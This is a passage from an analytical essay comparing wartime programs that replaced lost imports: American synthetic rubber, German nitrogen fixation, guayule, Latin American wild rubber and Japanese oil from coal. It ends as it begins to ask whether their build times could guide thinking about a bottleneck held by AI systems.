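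Production fell far short in 1943, the year the committee had called critical. The committee had hoped for 425,000 tons of GR-S and neoprene by the end of that year, and had warned that a delay of only four months could cut this to less than half. The plants made 217,235 tons of all synthetics in 1943, including 1,373 tons of butyl, of which planners had wanted about 60,000. GR-S and neoprene therefore came to at most 216,000 tons, or 51 percent of what the committee had hoped for. The committee had also written that supplies would run out if the plants made only 200,000 tons of GR-S. They made less than that, but supplies lasted, partly because the government cut military allocations and exports and the Allies did not invade France that year.

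If the government had kept its April 1942 plan, with 40,000 tons from alcohol and the rest from petroleum, GR-S output in 1943 would probably have been a small fraction of the actual total. So the farm-state senators, whose motives were as commercial as the oil companies', did more to speed up the program than anyone in charge of it.

### Why synthetic could not replace natural rubber

GR-S was worse than natural rubber for tires in two ways. It generated more heat each time it flexed, and it lacked tack, the stickiness that holds the layers of an unvulcanized tire together while workers build it.

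Heat was the greater problem in large tires. A tire heats up as it flexes, and the heat escapes slowly through thick rubber, so a heavy truck tire runs hotter than a car tire. By 1942 manufacturers could make tires for light cars entirely from GR-S, but they still had to add a lot of natural rubber to combat and heavy-duty tires, which Conant and colleagues put at about 70 percent of the army's requirements. Neoprene matched natural rubber in these tires, so the committee wanted 20,000 tons more of it, but making it took large amounts of electricity and scarce materials.

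Planners underestimated how much natural rubber the country would still need. Advisers told the committee that products would need no more than 10 percent natural rubber and that the country might need none after 1944. At the end of the war natural rubber still made up about 30 percent of total requirements, according to Solo, and large truck and aircraft tires had to be made entirely from it. Because of this mistake, synthetic rubber piled up while natural rubber ran short. Stocks of synthetic rose from 43,806 tons to 104,495 tons in the first half of 1944.

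The tire factories were a second limit. Rubber has to be milled, which means passing it through heavy rollers that soften it and mix in other ingredients. Blends of synthetic and natural rubber took longer to mill. The committee reported that synthetic rubber needed about a third more time in the factory, and it expected a shortage of manufacturing capacity in 1944. It recommended postponing a decision on new machinery until the spring of 1943 because methods were improving quickly. Field finds that the shortage came as predicted and limited output from January to August 1944. After that, the tire makers ran short of labour, and in early 1945 they ran short of carbon black, a fine soot that strengthens rubber.

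Chemistry did not fix the 30 percent, though. According to Solo, Germany in 1943 used 90,000 tons of synthetic rubber, 50,000 tons of reclaimed rubber and only 4,000 tons of natural rubber. It had been making synthetic tires for years longer than the United States, and it had no choice. German tires may have been worse, and the German army depended less on trucks than the American one did. Still, the figures suggest that a country under enough pressure could manage with much less natural rubber than American manufacturers thought necessary, if it accepted tires that wore out sooner.

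### When the shortage ended, and for whom

Measured in total tons, new production covered essential needs in the first half of 1944. The committee's estimate of needs for 1943 works out at about 48,000 tons a month. Field's total for butadiene up to June 1944, minus the 1943 output, is enough to make about 53,000 tons of GR-S a month in the first half of 1944. Needs had grown by then, so it is reasonable to date the crossover to the second quarter, as American Affairs does. Replacing the rubber therefore took about as long as Germany had needed to replace its nitrogen.

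Some uses, including heavy bomber tires, still required natural rubber throughout the war. In 1945 the War Production Board forecast that the country would run out of natural rubber in 1946 if it had to invade Japan, and controls on its use continued after the Japanese surrender. A single replacement time for rubber would therefore be misleading. Workers driving to factories on recapped tires could expect relief in 1944, while the air force depended on the remaining stock of natural rubber and small imports until the war ended.

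Writers who call the program a triumph mostly judge it by 1944 and 1945, when it was making more GR-S than manufacturers could use. Solo judges it by what the government had promised for 1943 and calls it a failure, with the country saved by "the fortunate turn of world events". The Soviet victory at Stalingrad and the postponement of the invasion gave the program an extra year. He doubts that anyone would have built the petroleum plants if the crisis had come on schedule. Field agrees about 1943 and adds that by 1944 the government had built too much capacity, of the wrong kind, with materials that other war programs needed.

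Field also suggests that the country may not have needed butadiene from petroleum to win the war. This is plausible, because the alcohol plants produced 64 percent more than their rated capacity in 1944. At that rate, another 120,000 tons of rated capacity, about one and a half plants the size of Institute, would have replaced all the butadiene made from petroleum.

Alcohol might then have become the constraint. Making all of the 1944 butadiene from alcohol would have taken at least 290 million gallons before losses, which are considerable in real plants. The country's capacity in 1942 was about 540 million gallons, and makers of smokeless powder needed alcohol too. An all-alcohol program would probably have been possible with more distilleries, which were fairly quick to build, and it would have delivered rubber sooner. But it would also have left the United States with a more expensive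 rubber industry in peacetime, and the companies that designed the program had been thinking about peacetime from the start.

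## What carried each country until the new plants delivered

American plants did not make enough synthetic rubber to cover essential needs until about the second quarter of 1944, more than two years after the fall of Singapore. Germany took about as long to replace its Chilean nitrate. In the meantime, both countries got by partly on stocks and partly by using less. The credit the crash programs deserve depends on how much of the shortfall the new plants had filled by the end of that period.

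### The American rubber balance

In September 1942 Conant and colleagues estimated US rubber supply and demand for the eighteen months from July 1942 to the end of 1943. The country had 578,000 long tons of natural rubber in stock and could expect to import 53,000 more, for a total of 631,000. Essential needs came to 842,000 tons, so the remaining 211,000 tons had to be synthetic.

| Essential use, July 1942 to December 1943 | Long tons |
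| --- | --- |
| Armed forces | 463,000 |
| Allies and other foreign countries | 215,000 |
| Trucks and buses | 87,000 |
| Hose, belting, insulation and other civilian goods | 73,000 |
| Private cars | 4,000 |
| Total | 842,000 |

At this rate the stock would run out in early August 1943, after a little over thirteen months. But if manufacturers kept the 120,000 tons of working inventory that the committee thought necessary, the rest would last only until the middle of May.

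The foreign share was slightly larger than the deficit. The stock and imports would have covered American uses alone, which came to 627,000 tons, but left almost nothing for 1944. The United States was short of rubber partly because its allies were short too. Jesse Jones told senators in the spring of 1942 that Britain had held 100,000 tons or less when Singapore fell, according to the newspaper report *Rubber Shortage*.

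### Saving tires

The 842,000 tons already reflected severe cuts. All civilian uses combined would get 111,000 tons of new rubber in 1943, in a country that had used about 600,000 tons a year before the war. The army had cut its requirements for natural rubber by about 45 percent and the navy by about 35 percent, partly by switching to reclaimed rubber. The committee found almost no further savings in the several hundred smaller products, such as hose and insulation. Every further cut officials were studying would have made the rubber last at most ten days longer.

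The biggest reserve of rubber was the roughly one million tons in the tires of American cars and trucks, but motorists were wearing out car tires eight times faster than they were being replaced. The committee expected half of them to need recapping by April 1943. Recapping, which bonds a new tread to a worn tire, could use mostly reclaimed rubber. But only about 60 of every 100 tires that owners brought in were sound enough to recap, and the rest had to be replaced with new ones.

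The committee wanted a speed limit of 35 miles per hour, which it expected to make tires last nearly 40 percent longer. It also wanted to hold the average car to 5,000 miles a year, down from 9,000 before the war. Together the two measures would cut tire wear to about 40 percent of the prewar rate, so cars might need about 100,000 tons of rubber a year instead of the usual 250,000. For 1943 the committee planned to rely mainly on 76,000 tons of reclaimed rubber and 54,000 tons of Thiokol, with only 3,000 tons of natural rubber.

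Most of the country had plenty of gasoline, but officials could ration it much more easily than they could limit mileage directly. Mileage had already dropped to about 6,700 a year, largely because motorists feared they could not buy new tires. The committee thought that if the government promised tires without limiting gasoline, people would go back to driving nearly as far and as fast as before. Tires for private cars would then take 250,000 to 300,000 tons of GR-S in 1943, which might be nearly all the plants could make.

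Jeffers, the Rubber Director, imposed the speed limit on 26 September 1942, and nationwide gasoline rationing took effect on 1 December, according to Field.

Scrap helped less than its volume suggests. A national drive that Roosevelt launched in June 1942 brought in about 400,000 tons, enough for about 300,000 tons of reclaimed rubber. The reclaiming plants could process about 350,000 tons a year, and adding much capacity would take roughly a year. Tires made with reclaimed rubber also lasted less than half as long as tires made of natural rubber, which lasted 25,000 to 30,000 miles. Rationing reduced the supply of scrap too, because drivers who could not get new tires kept their old ones.

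### Why the stock lasted through 1943

By the end of 1943, GR-S output had not reached even the 200,000 tons that the committee had called too little. Yet the natural rubber stock at the end of that year was 139,594 tons, according to Field (2026) in *The World War II US Rubber Famine*.

The table compares the committee's balance with an estimate of what happened. The estimate assumes that imports matched the forecast, and it counts the synthetic rubber made by the end of 1943, except for 44,000 tons still in store. Total use is the amount that makes the figures add up.

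| Long tons | Committee's balance | Estimated outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Natural rubber in store, 1 July 1942 | 578,000 | 578,000 |
| Imports | 53,000 | 53,000 |
| Synthetic rubber used | 211,000 | 175,000 |
| Total use, including exports | 842,000 | 666,000 |
| Natural rubber left, end of 1943 | 0 | 140,000 |

New plants contributed about 175,000 tons, and total use was about 176,000 tons below what the committee had called essential. New production and lower use therefore each closed about half the gap, even though the committee's figure already left out most civilian driving.

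It is less clear who went without. American factories used 394,442 tons of rubber of all kinds in 1942 and 488,525 in 1943. If they used half of the 1942 total in the second half of that year, they used about 686,000 tons over the eighteen months. That is slightly more than the estimate of total use, so at least one input must be a few percent off. Still, little raw rubber can have been left to export, so most of the 215,000 tons planned for foreign countries must have reached them as finished goods, come from somewhere else, or not arrived at all.

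The Combined Raw Materials Board, an American and British body that allocated scarce materials, redirected Ceylon's rubber to the United States and the Soviet Union. Field thinks the United States would have run out of natural rubber in 1944 without these shipments.

American factories used about 35,000 tons of rubber a month in the first half of 1943, compared with 65,000 in 1941, according to FRED's *Crude Rubber Consumption for United States*. By November 1943 they were using 52,800, more than the monthly average for 1939. Consumption recovered as the alcohol plants came into full production, several months before new supply covered all essential needs.

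Postponing the invasion of France also preserved the stock. American factories used about 222,000 tons more in 1944 than in 1943, and Field takes this increase as a rough measure of the extra rubber an invasion in 1943 would have required. By that measure, the government would have been about 83,000 tons short even if it had used up the whole stock at the end of 1943. This probably overstates the shortfall, since some of the extra rubber went into civilian tires, as the committee had planned. But the government could not have run the stock down to nothing, which would have made the shortfall larger.

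Natural rubber stocks peaked at 634,152 tons in April 1942 and fell to 93,650 tons by the end of 1944, the lowest year-end level of the war. That was less than twice the one-month supply that the committee thought American manufacturers needed to keep working. By then the army was taking tires off vehicles in its motor pools at home to send to Europe. It also accepted new vehicles without spare tires, and some without any tires.

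### Why the stockpile was not larger

American companies held only 125,800 tons of rubber at the end of 1939, about eleven weeks' use. Field (2023), in *The U.S. Rubber Famine during World War II*, points out that small stocks made sense for them because rubber was cheap and arrived reliably, and a large stock tied up money and could lose value.

The US government started buying slowly. In April 1939 Senator James Byrnes suggested a stock of 825,000 tons of rubber, to protect against higher prices rather than a complete cutoff. In June the government traded cotton to Britain for about 90,000 tons. Malayan growers feared that the Americans would later dump the rubber on the market, so the agreement kept it in storage for seven years except in a major war emergency. Congress also provided $100 million for strategic materials that June, but agencies had spent only $13 million of it when France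 fell a year later.

From June 1940 a company under Jones's control was the country's only buyer of rubber. It would not pay more than 18.5 cents a pound, and Field thinks a more flexible limit would almost certainly have brought in much more rubber. In June 1941 officials raised the stockpile target to 1.2 million tons, about twice what the country ever accumulated. Drew Pearson, a columnist hostile to Jones, reported that Jones had refused to pay for moving rubber by rail from San Francisco. Ships therefore went on through the Panama Canal to New York instead of returning to Asia for more. In October 1941 a warehouse fire in Massachusetts destroyed more than 15,000 tons, about a week's use at the time.

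Jones told the senators in 1942 that the British and Dutch had refused to believe their colonies would be lost, and that he had to threaten them with American synthetic plants to get deliveries. If this is true, he had already used the threat that Field says he should have made.

The government could also have built a larger stock by limiting rubber use. Had it held use in 1941 to the 1939 level, the stock would have been about 190,000 tons larger, almost enough to remove the deficit that the committee found a year later. This would have needed no extra ships and no higher price, but it would have meant rationing civilians in peacetime.

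### German nitrate in the first winter

Germany had much less nitrate in store. The Belgian army left more than 20,000 tons behind when it retreated from Antwerp, and German companies held their own stocks, but explosives makers needed 20,000 tons in November 1914 alone. Late in 1914 Haber estimated the remaining stocks at about 14,000 tons. He may not have counted the Antwerp nitrate, but adding it would bring the total to only about 34,000 tons, less than two months' supply at November's rate.

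BASF began making nitric acid from its ammonia in May 1915, five months after the Battle of the Falkland Islands. By the formula for cover time, explosives makers should have run out of nitrate around February and waited about three months for more. German munitions production did not stop, however. Some nitrogen still came from Norway, where the main producer, Norsk Hydro, sold about 13 percent of its output to Germany. Cyanamide and coal companies were also turning some ammonia into acid. These sources were small, and it is uncertain whether they filled the gap. The army's stated need may also have been higher than its actual use. It does seem clear that the Antwerp nitrate added about a month of supply, which helped but was far from enough to last until the new plants opened.

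### Nitrogen taken from the farms

Farmers had been using most of Germany's nitrogen, and the army took some of their share while the new plants were expanding. Oppau's ammonia went to munitions from late 1914, so coke ovens remained the farmers' main source, but the ovens' output was falling too.

By a rough estimate, if farmers received all the coke-oven nitrogen and nothing else, they had about a third to two-fifths of their prewar supply. The figures in Hindenburg's letter of September 1916 imply that coke-oven ammonia contained about 79,000 tons of nitrogen a year, while the 313,000 tons of ammonium sulphate that the ovens yielded in 1916 contained about 63,000. Germany had used 222,500 tons of nitrogen in 1913. If explosives makers took a fifth of the Chilean nitrate that year, as they did worldwide, about 199,000 tons were left, nearly all for farmers. The wartime share would be higher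 if farmers also received some cyanamide, and lower if the army took some of the coke-oven nitrogen.

The fields lost proportionally less nitrogen, because farmers also used manure. In 1900 manure supplied about nine-tenths of the nitrogen they applied as fertilizer. That share had certainly fallen by 1914, as farmers bought more nitrate. But manure depends on livestock, and Germany had imported much of its animal feed from Russia, now an enemy. Less feed meant fewer or thinner animals, and so less manure.

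For farmers who had never used it, cyanamide was also a poor replacement. Many had trouble applying it in spring, and a suitable spreading machine became available only at the end of 1915. Most of the expansion in producing nitrogen from the air was still being planned or built that year, when Max Sering, who headed the War Ministry's scientific commission, wrote that this nitrogen had already made up for the loss of Chilean nitrate.

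### How much of the hunger came from the blockade

Harrison (2019), in *World War I*, gives weekly food consumption per person in 1918:

| Food | Germany (pounds) | Share of prewar level | Britain (pounds) | Share of prewar level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bread and flour | 4.06 | 63% | 6.57 | 107% |
| Meat | 0.49 | 22% | 1.54 | 62% |
| Fats | 0.15 | 27% | 0.45 | 88% |

He also cites an estimate of 750,000 hunger deaths in Germany and none in Britain, although before the war Germany had imported only 20 to 25 percent of its calories and Britain 60 percent. Losing all imported food would by itself have cut German consumption by at most a quarter. Consumption fell by far more than that, so German farms must have produced less, or the army must have taken a larger share.

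The historian Gerd Hardach argued that the war's demands on the economy contributed more to Germany's economic decline than the blockade did. Harrison illustrates this with a simple model in which peacetime Germany grows most of its food and imports the rest at the world price. A blockade stops the imports, so the price rises, people eat less, and farmers grow some extra food at high cost. The loss falls mainly on the 20 to 25 percent of the supply that used to be imported. Mobilization takes men, horses, machinery and nitrates from the farms, which raises the cost of the whole home harvest, so Harrison concludes that it probably did more harm than the blockade.

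The argument depends on how much each shock raised costs, which the model does not measure. A mild shock to the whole harvest could do less harm than a severe one to a quarter of the food supply. The argument also does not settle how to count Germany's break with its suppliers. Countries that became enemies had accounted for 36 percent of German trade, and Harrison regards much of the "blockade" as a decision by those countries not to trade with Germany. 1914-1918-online's *Food and Nutrition (Germany)* adds that France and Britain pressed neutral countries to hold back exports such as Danish dairy products. It also reports that German landowners had sold much of their rye to Russia just before the war.

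The fertilizer record supports Hardach for the later years. In 1915 and 1916 the blockade and the army's demands both kept nitrogen from the farms. By early 1917 German plants were fixing as much nitrogen as the country had once imported from Chile, and by 1918 considerably more. Farmers still went short because the army was using it for shells. The worst hunger therefore came when Germany had already replaced its lost nitrogen imports.

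### What the rubber shortage cost American factories

Americans did not starve, and Field looks for the harm in productivity. Total factor productivity, which is output divided by a combined measure of labour and capital, fell in American manufacturing between 1941 and 1945, contrary to the common belief that wartime production taught factories lasting efficiency. Workers got faster at making tanks and aircraft, but this only partly made up for the productivity lost in switching to unfamiliar products, and factories stopped making most of those products when the war ended.

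Field thinks the rubber shortage made the fall worse. Synthetic blends took more labour to process. Tire makers lost production time when supplies ran short, and in early 1945 a lack of carbon black cut their working week from seven days to six. Their idle machines still counted as capital. The speed limit and gasoline rationing made it harder for workers to get to their jobs and slowed truck deliveries. Building the synthetic plants also took boilers, pumps and steel from other war industries.

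These effects are plausible, but Field does not estimate how much of the fall they caused, and he considers the change in products the main cause. The timing only partly fits his argument. Productivity partly recovered in 1943, when American factories had far less rubber than in 1941, and fell again in 1944, when rubber use was much higher. The 1944 fall coincided with the bottleneck in processing blends, but also with a nationwide labour shortage. The rubber shortage probably slowed American industry, but nobody has shown that the effect was large.

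### Plants, stocks and doing without

If none of the synthetic plants had opened by the end of 1943 and Americans had still used as much rubber as they did, the stock would have run out in early December, rather than in August as the committee had expected. Cutting use below the committee's figure therefore added about four months. No such saving could have been enough in 1944, when American factories used 710,783 tons and Latin America sent 32,800 of the 120,000 tons officials had once expected.

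For the first eighteen months or so, the facts support Olson's view that a rich country can give up far more of a material than its peacetime use suggests. Driving used a large share of American rubber, and much of that driving was not essential. But the savings had limits, and the committee found it could make the stock last only ten days longer. After 1943 the plants were indispensable, as advocates of crash programs claim.

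Field is also right to emphasize preparation, though the evidence reflects better on Jones than Field's account does. If the United States had held only its 1939 stock of 125,800 tons when Singapore fell, and had used rubber at the reduced rate of 1942, it would have run out within about four months, before any large synthetic plant existed. The country got through 1942 on the 400,000 tons it added to its stock in 1940 and 1941, most of it bought by Jones's company.

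Germany had no comparable stock of nitrate, so for more than two years it relied on nitrogen diverted from farms. This kept the guns supplied but left less food for the population. Germans were poorer and already hungry, and could give up food far less easily than Americans could give up driving.

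## Wartime substitution programs that failed or came too late

Germany replaced its lost nitrogen imports, and the United States its lost rubber imports, in about two years each. Governments in both world wars also backed substitutes that produced little or came too late. These programs are much less remembered, but they are a better test of whether money and urgency are enough.

### Guayule

Three weeks after the fall of Singapore, Congress provided $45 million for an Emergency Rubber Project. The project tried several plants, including goldenrod and a Russian dandelion, but put most of its effort into guayule, a desert shrub from northern Mexico. Roberts (1946) explains in the official report, *The Emergency Rubber Project*, that early in 1942 nobody knew whether companies could expand synthetic rubber production quickly, or whether the product would work in tires. Manufacturers, however,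 had already used guayule rubber for about forty years.

The Intercontinental Rubber Company had worked out how to extract rubber from guayule, a wild Mexican shrub. It crushed the shrubs in rotating drums of polished stones, then let the rubber float to the top of settling tanks. In 1910 guayule supplied 19 percent of the raw material for American rubber goods, according to Field. Revolution in Mexico then disrupted the business, and in 1916 the company took seeds to the United States to grow guayule as a crop.

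Guayule stayed a minor crop because it was expensive. Time's *The Why of Guayule* puts its cost at 12 to 15 cents a pound, against 5 to 10 cents for plantation rubber, and adds that it was too soft to replace plantation rubber completely in tires. Field, however, thinks it was a nearly perfect substitute in most uses. The quality probably depended on the processing. Distillations magazine's *Behind the Barbed Wire of Manzanar* (2011) reports that Japanese American scientists interned in a California camp built mills from washing-machine and car parts and made guayule rubber with less resin. Tests suggested that it was about 36 percent stronger than the rubber from the project's main station at Salinas.

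The law first limited planting to 75,000 acres, according to the U.S. Code, or 50,000, according to Field. In October 1942, after the Baruch committee reported, Congress raised the limit to 500,000 acres, which officials expected to yield 80,000 long tons a year. The project planted about 32,000 acres, according to the Los Angeles Times (1988), with more than 1,000 scientists and 9,000 labourers. Its mills eventually made 15 tons of rubber a day. A full year at that rate would have produced about 5,500 tons, less than 1 percent of what American factories used in 1944.

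The main trouble was that guayule takes four years to mature, so shrubs planted in the spring of 1942 would not be ready until 1946. Thomas Edison, who spent his last years looking for a rubber plant that would grow in the United States, had for this reason ruled guayule out as an emergency source. Farmers whom the government had pressed to grow it soon wanted to go back to crops that paid better. Most of the planted land was ploughed up before it yielded much rubber.

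Even harvesting all 32,000 acres would have given only about 20,000 long tons of rubber, or ten to eleven days of American use at the 1944 rate. This estimate uses the yield implied by the official forecast, about 0.64 long tons an acre, and counts each shrub once because mills can extract its rubber only once.

Guayule could have helped if the government had started earlier. Eisenhower's 1930 report on rubber had proposed subsidizing 400,000 acres of it. Field calculates that if farmers had planted 100,000 acres a year from 1935, each harvest from 1939 on would have yielded 71,400 tons. Three harvests would have provided a stockpile of about 214,000 tons before Singapore fell, close to the 211,000-ton shortfall that the Baruch committee later identified. But the government would have had to start subsidizing an expensive crop during the Depression, when plantation rubber was very cheap.

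### Wild rubber from Latin America

American officials expected a great deal of rubber from the Amazon forest's many rubber trees. In the spring of 1942 the United States agreed with 26 governments in South and Central America to buy all the rubber their countries did not need. The table compares the forecasts with the deliveries for the whole region. Field does not break the figures down by country.

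| Year | Forecast (long tons) | Delivered (long tons) | Share of forecast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1943 | 60,000 | 26,200 | 44% |
| 1944 | 120,000 | 32,800 | 27% |

The agreements do not seem to have raised output much. Field estimates that Africa, South America and Mexico together could supply about 30,000 tons a year, or two weeks of American use at the 1941 rate. Latin America's deliveries in 1944 were only slightly larger than that, so most of the rubber probably came from trees already being tapped.

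Wild rubber trees grow far apart, so collecting more rubber takes many more tappers. Plantations would have solved that problem, but leaf blight destroyed them in Brazil. Henry Ford began planting there in 1928, on a grant of 2.5 million acres, and moved to a second site in 1934 after the blight ruined the first. His company sold both in 1945 at a loss of about $20 million. The blight did not affect Firestone's plantation in Liberia, which supplied almost a quarter of American rubber imports in 1943 but only about 2 percent of the rubber the country used.

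The program fell far short of its target, but the wild rubber was still valuable because by 1944 natural rubber was the scarce ingredient in tires. Without the 59,000 tons that Latin America sent in 1943 and 1944, the American stock would have fallen below 35,000 tons by the end of 1944, less than manufacturers needed to keep working.

### Japan's oil from coal

Japan had far more time than the United States or Germany. In 1932 it produced only about a seventh of its petroleum, but it had large coal reserves. In August 1937, a month after full-scale war with China began, the government drew up a Seven Year Plan for 87 synthetic fuel plants costing ¥750 million (Stranges 2003, *Synthetic Fuel Production in Prewar and World War II Japan*). By 1944 the plants were to make a million kilolitres each of gasoline and fuel oil a year, enough for half of civilian demand.

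The plants were to use three processes. Hydrogenation combines coal with hydrogen at high pressure to make liquid fuel. The Fischer-Tropsch process first turns coal and steam into carbon monoxide and hydrogen, then passes the gases over a catalyst to build up chains of carbon atoms:

nCO + (2n + 1)H₂ → CₙH₂ₙ₊₂ + nH₂O

Low-temperature carbonization is much simpler. Operators heat coal to 500–700°C without air and distil oil from the tar that comes off.

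Stranges gives the plan and the number of plants. The 1944 output comes from Thornton (1947), in *Japanese Research on Fuels*, which summarizes the findings of an American naval mission. The last column is the average output of the plants Japan built divided by the average output the plan expected per plant.

| Process | Plants planned | Plants built | Planned output (kilolitres a year) | Output in 1944 (kilolitres) | Output per plant, as share of plan |
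| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hydrogenation | 10 | 2 | 1,000,000 | 700 | 0.4% |
| Fischer-Tropsch | 11 | 3 | 500,000 | 17,800 | 13% |
| Carbonization | 66 | about 10 | 500,000 | 95,400 | about 126% |
| Total | 87 | 15 | 2,000,000 | 113,900 | |

In its best year, the program made less than 6 percent of its target. Stranges blames haste. Japanese chemists had done excellent laboratory work on both of the harder processes, but engineers built full-sized plants before learning enough from pilot plants.

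The Fischer-Tropsch plants support this explanation. Mitsui, a trading house whose only heavy industry was coal mining, bought the Japanese rights from a German company in 1937 for ¥7.2 million. It had already started building a plant at Miike, in southern Japan, which began production in May 1940. A government institute's pilot plant for the process never ran for more than a few days at a time, and engineers shut it down once Miike opened. The cooling tubes at Miike leaked, so operators could not control the temperature. The Japanese-made catalyst was also weak, and the local coal gave too little gas. In 1943, its best year, the plant made 14,000 tons against a capacity of 30,000. Another plant of the same size, at Amagasaki, made 200 kilolitres in 1943 and 130 in 1944.

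Hydrogenation went even worse. The navy had made it the first priority, but Mitsui had failed to get a licence from the British company ICI. The process also needs large high-pressure vessels, and Japan lacked both the alloy steel and the factories to make them.

Carbonization fell short because Japan built only about 10 of the 66 planned plants, not because of haste. The plants it did build made more on average than the plan expected of them. Steel, nickel and equipment were scarce, and the falling yen made imports expensive. By 1940 the government was struggling to finance the plan and limited its support to plants that companies had already built or scheduled. Carbonization also leaves about 65 percent of the coal as a solid fuel called semicoke. All 66 plants would have produced over four million tons of it a year, and Stranges says it had no market.

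When Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, it had 60 million barrels of oil in store. It needed about 30 million a year and produced 2.5 million, so the stock would have lasted 26 months. If its planned coal-to-oil plants had been running at full output, the stock would have lasted about four years. Japan planned to use the stock until oil arrived from the Dutch East Indies, which it conquered by March 1942. The wells there met expectations by mid-1943, but American submarines sank so many tankers that Japan's supplies fell rapidly in 1944. The coal-to-oil plants made 717,000 barrels that year, less than 3 percent of a year's needs. By the end of the war, the navy was making fuel from pine roots and soybeans.

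Germany used the same two harder processes successfully, and by 1945 it had 12 hydrogenation plants, 9 Fischer-Tropsch plants and almost twenty years of industrial experience with synthetic fuel. Japan asked IG Farben for technical help only in the last year of the war.

### Methyl rubber in Germany

The blockade of 1914 cut Germany off from plantation rubber as well as nitrate. Before the war, chemists at Bayer had made a synthetic called methyl rubber from dimethylbutadiene, a close relative of the butadiene in GR-S, and Bayer put it into production during the war. A batch took weeks or months to polymerize, whereas GR-S later took about half a day. Methyl rubber was good enough for hard items such as battery cases but made poor tires. Many German army trucks ended the war on steel tires, and Bayer gave up methyl rubber when natural rubber became available again.

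Bayer was one of the most capable chemical companies in the world and had the same four years of war as BASF, but it lacked a fast reaction and a rubber that manufacturers could use in tires. IG Farben, which Bayer joined in 1925, developed Buna S only in 1929, eleven years after the armistice.

### Allied nitrogen

Britain and the United States also tried to fix their own nitrogen during the First World War. The British government planned an ammonia works at Billingham, in north-east England, but had not finished it when the war ended. The American government built two plants at Muscle Shoals, Alabama, in 1917 and 1918. One used an American variation on the Haber-Bosch process and never worked properly. The other used the cyanamide process, which an American company had been running for years at Niagara Falls. It worked, but was ready only around the time of the armistice.

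Travis writes that other countries could not match the German chemists and engineers. Most of the people who knew how to make ammonia under pressure were in Germany, including Haber's English assistant, Robert Le Rossignol. The Germans interned him as an enemy alien when war broke out, then released him in 1915 to work for a lamp manufacturer in Berlin. He did not return to England until December 1918. Britain's own inventors were far behind. Ernest Kilburn Scott urged the country to develop nitrogen fixation in 1912, but by the war he had only a laboratory-scale electric furnace at a London polytechnic.

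The Allies got by despite these failures because Chilean nitrate kept arriving, even though submarines attacked the ships. Travis repeats a story, perhaps apocryphal, that at the height of the submarine campaign a member of the British War Cabinet asked a dinner companion what nitrate was. If the submarines had stopped the nitrate in 1917, the Allies would have had no large German-style nitrogen plants to fall back on. The plants at Muscle Shoals and Billingham are therefore weak evidence of how a country copes with a real cutoff, though they give some idea of how long such plants take to build.

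### What the successes had in common

Programs within one country are the fairest to compare, because they shared a government, a war and a shortage of steel. Four pairs are available:

- In the United States, the plants that made butadiene from alcohol, a long-established process, did better than most of those that used petroleum.
- At Muscle Shoals the cyanamide plant worked and the high-pressure ammonia plant did not.
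- In Germany during the First World War, cyanamide output grew twentyfold while methyl rubber remained a poor stopgap.
- In Japan the carbonization plants did better than planned, and the Fischer-Tropsch plants reached 13 percent of the planned rate.

In all four pairs, the process that engineers had already run at plant scale did better. These processes were also simpler, which might explain the result, but the Haber-Bosch process is evidence against that. It was harder than anything else on the list, and it succeeded because BASF had spent four years before the war learning to run it.

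A working factory to copy was neither sufficient nor necessary for success. Guayule mills had run for decades, but nobody could make the shrub grow faster. American oil companies had never made butadiene from petroleum on a large scale, yet by 1944 they were making 196,000 tons a year. They had experience building complicated factories, and factories that made butadiene from alcohol supplied the country while the oil companies solved their problems. Bayer was just as experienced, but it failed with methyl rubber because its chemists did not yet have a good product to make.

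Access to steel, nickel and catalysts mattered more than access to basic feedstock, which nearly every program had in plenty at home. Japan estimated that it had enough coal for at least 400 years, but it was short of all three of the other materials. Lack of time explains only some of the failures. The war ended too soon for Muscle Shoals, Billingham and guayule, but Japan had seven years and still failed.

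| Program | Began | Output against aim | Working plant to copy | Main obstacle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| German cyanamide and Haber-Bosch ammonia | 1914 | At least 1.5 times the lost imports by 1918 | Yes | Coal, power and labour shortages |
| American GR-S, butadiene from alcohol | 1942 | 64% above rated capacity in 1944 | Yes, abroad | Late start |
| American GR-S, butadiene from petroleum | 1942 | Little in 1943, 196,000 tons in 1944 | No | Complex plants, scarce parts |
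| American guayule | 1942 | At most 7% of the 80,000 tons a year expected | Yes | Four years to mature |
| Latin American wild rubber | 1942 | 27% of forecast in 1944 | Existing tapping | Scattered trees, leaf blight |
| Japanese carbonization | 1937 | 19% of target in 1944 | Yes | Too few plants built |
| Japanese Fischer-Tropsch | 1937 | 4% of target in 1944 | Abroad, under licence | Faults in full-sized plants |
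| Japanese hydrogenation | 1937 | Under 0.1% of target in 1944 | Abroad, without a licence | Pressure vessels, alloy steel |
| German methyl rubber | First World War | Small amounts of poor rubber | No | Slow reaction, weak product |
| Muscle Shoals cyanamide | 1917–18 | Ready only at the armistice | Yes | War ended |
| Muscle Shoals ammonia | 1917–18 | Never worked properly | No | Untested process |
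| British ammonia | 1917–18 | Unfinished at the armistice | No | Inexperience, war ended |

Most of the programs in the table fell far short, so the two famous ones are not typical. But a country needs only one of its programs for a material to work. The American government could waste money on guayule because it was also paying for GR-S. Counting the times a country had to replace a lost supply is therefore more useful than counting programs. Of the four cases here, German nitrogen in the First World War and American rubber in the Second were successfully replaced, while German rubber in the First and Japanese oil in the Second were not.

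Two successes out of four is very weak evidence. Even if the four were a random sample, which they are not, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true success rate would run from about 7 to 93 percent. The count also depends on which programs are included. Germany's synthetic rubber and fuel programs in the Second World War also worked, at least until Allied bombers reached the fuel plants. Germany began both programs years before it lost its imports, but so did Japan. Including the two German programs makes the count four successes out of six, with an interval of about 22 to 96 percent.

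The cyanamide works at Piesteritz, the alcohol plant at Institute and the cyanamide plant at Muscle Shoals each took nine months to about a year to build, and all three copied processes already running elsewhere. BASF needed 50 months to get from a laboratory apparatus to the Oppau plant. These few cases suggest that copying a proven process takes about a year and finishing a new one takes at least four. Miike is an important exception. Mitsui had a German licence and German-designed converters but still needed about four years to start the plant, which never ran above half its capacity.

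## The case for and against applying this record to AI systems

The building times of the wartime programs are a useful guide to an AI-held bottleneck only if the conditions behind them would also hold for a service that an AI system provides.

Few writers have looked to history for such a guide. In an online essay, Reddy compares concentrated control of AI with Britain's network of undersea telegraph cables. In August 1914 Britain cut Germany's cables, forcing German messages onto routes Britain could monitor or block. Reddy thinks this power lasted only while the alternatives were worse or more expensive, and that radio and rival cables eroded it.

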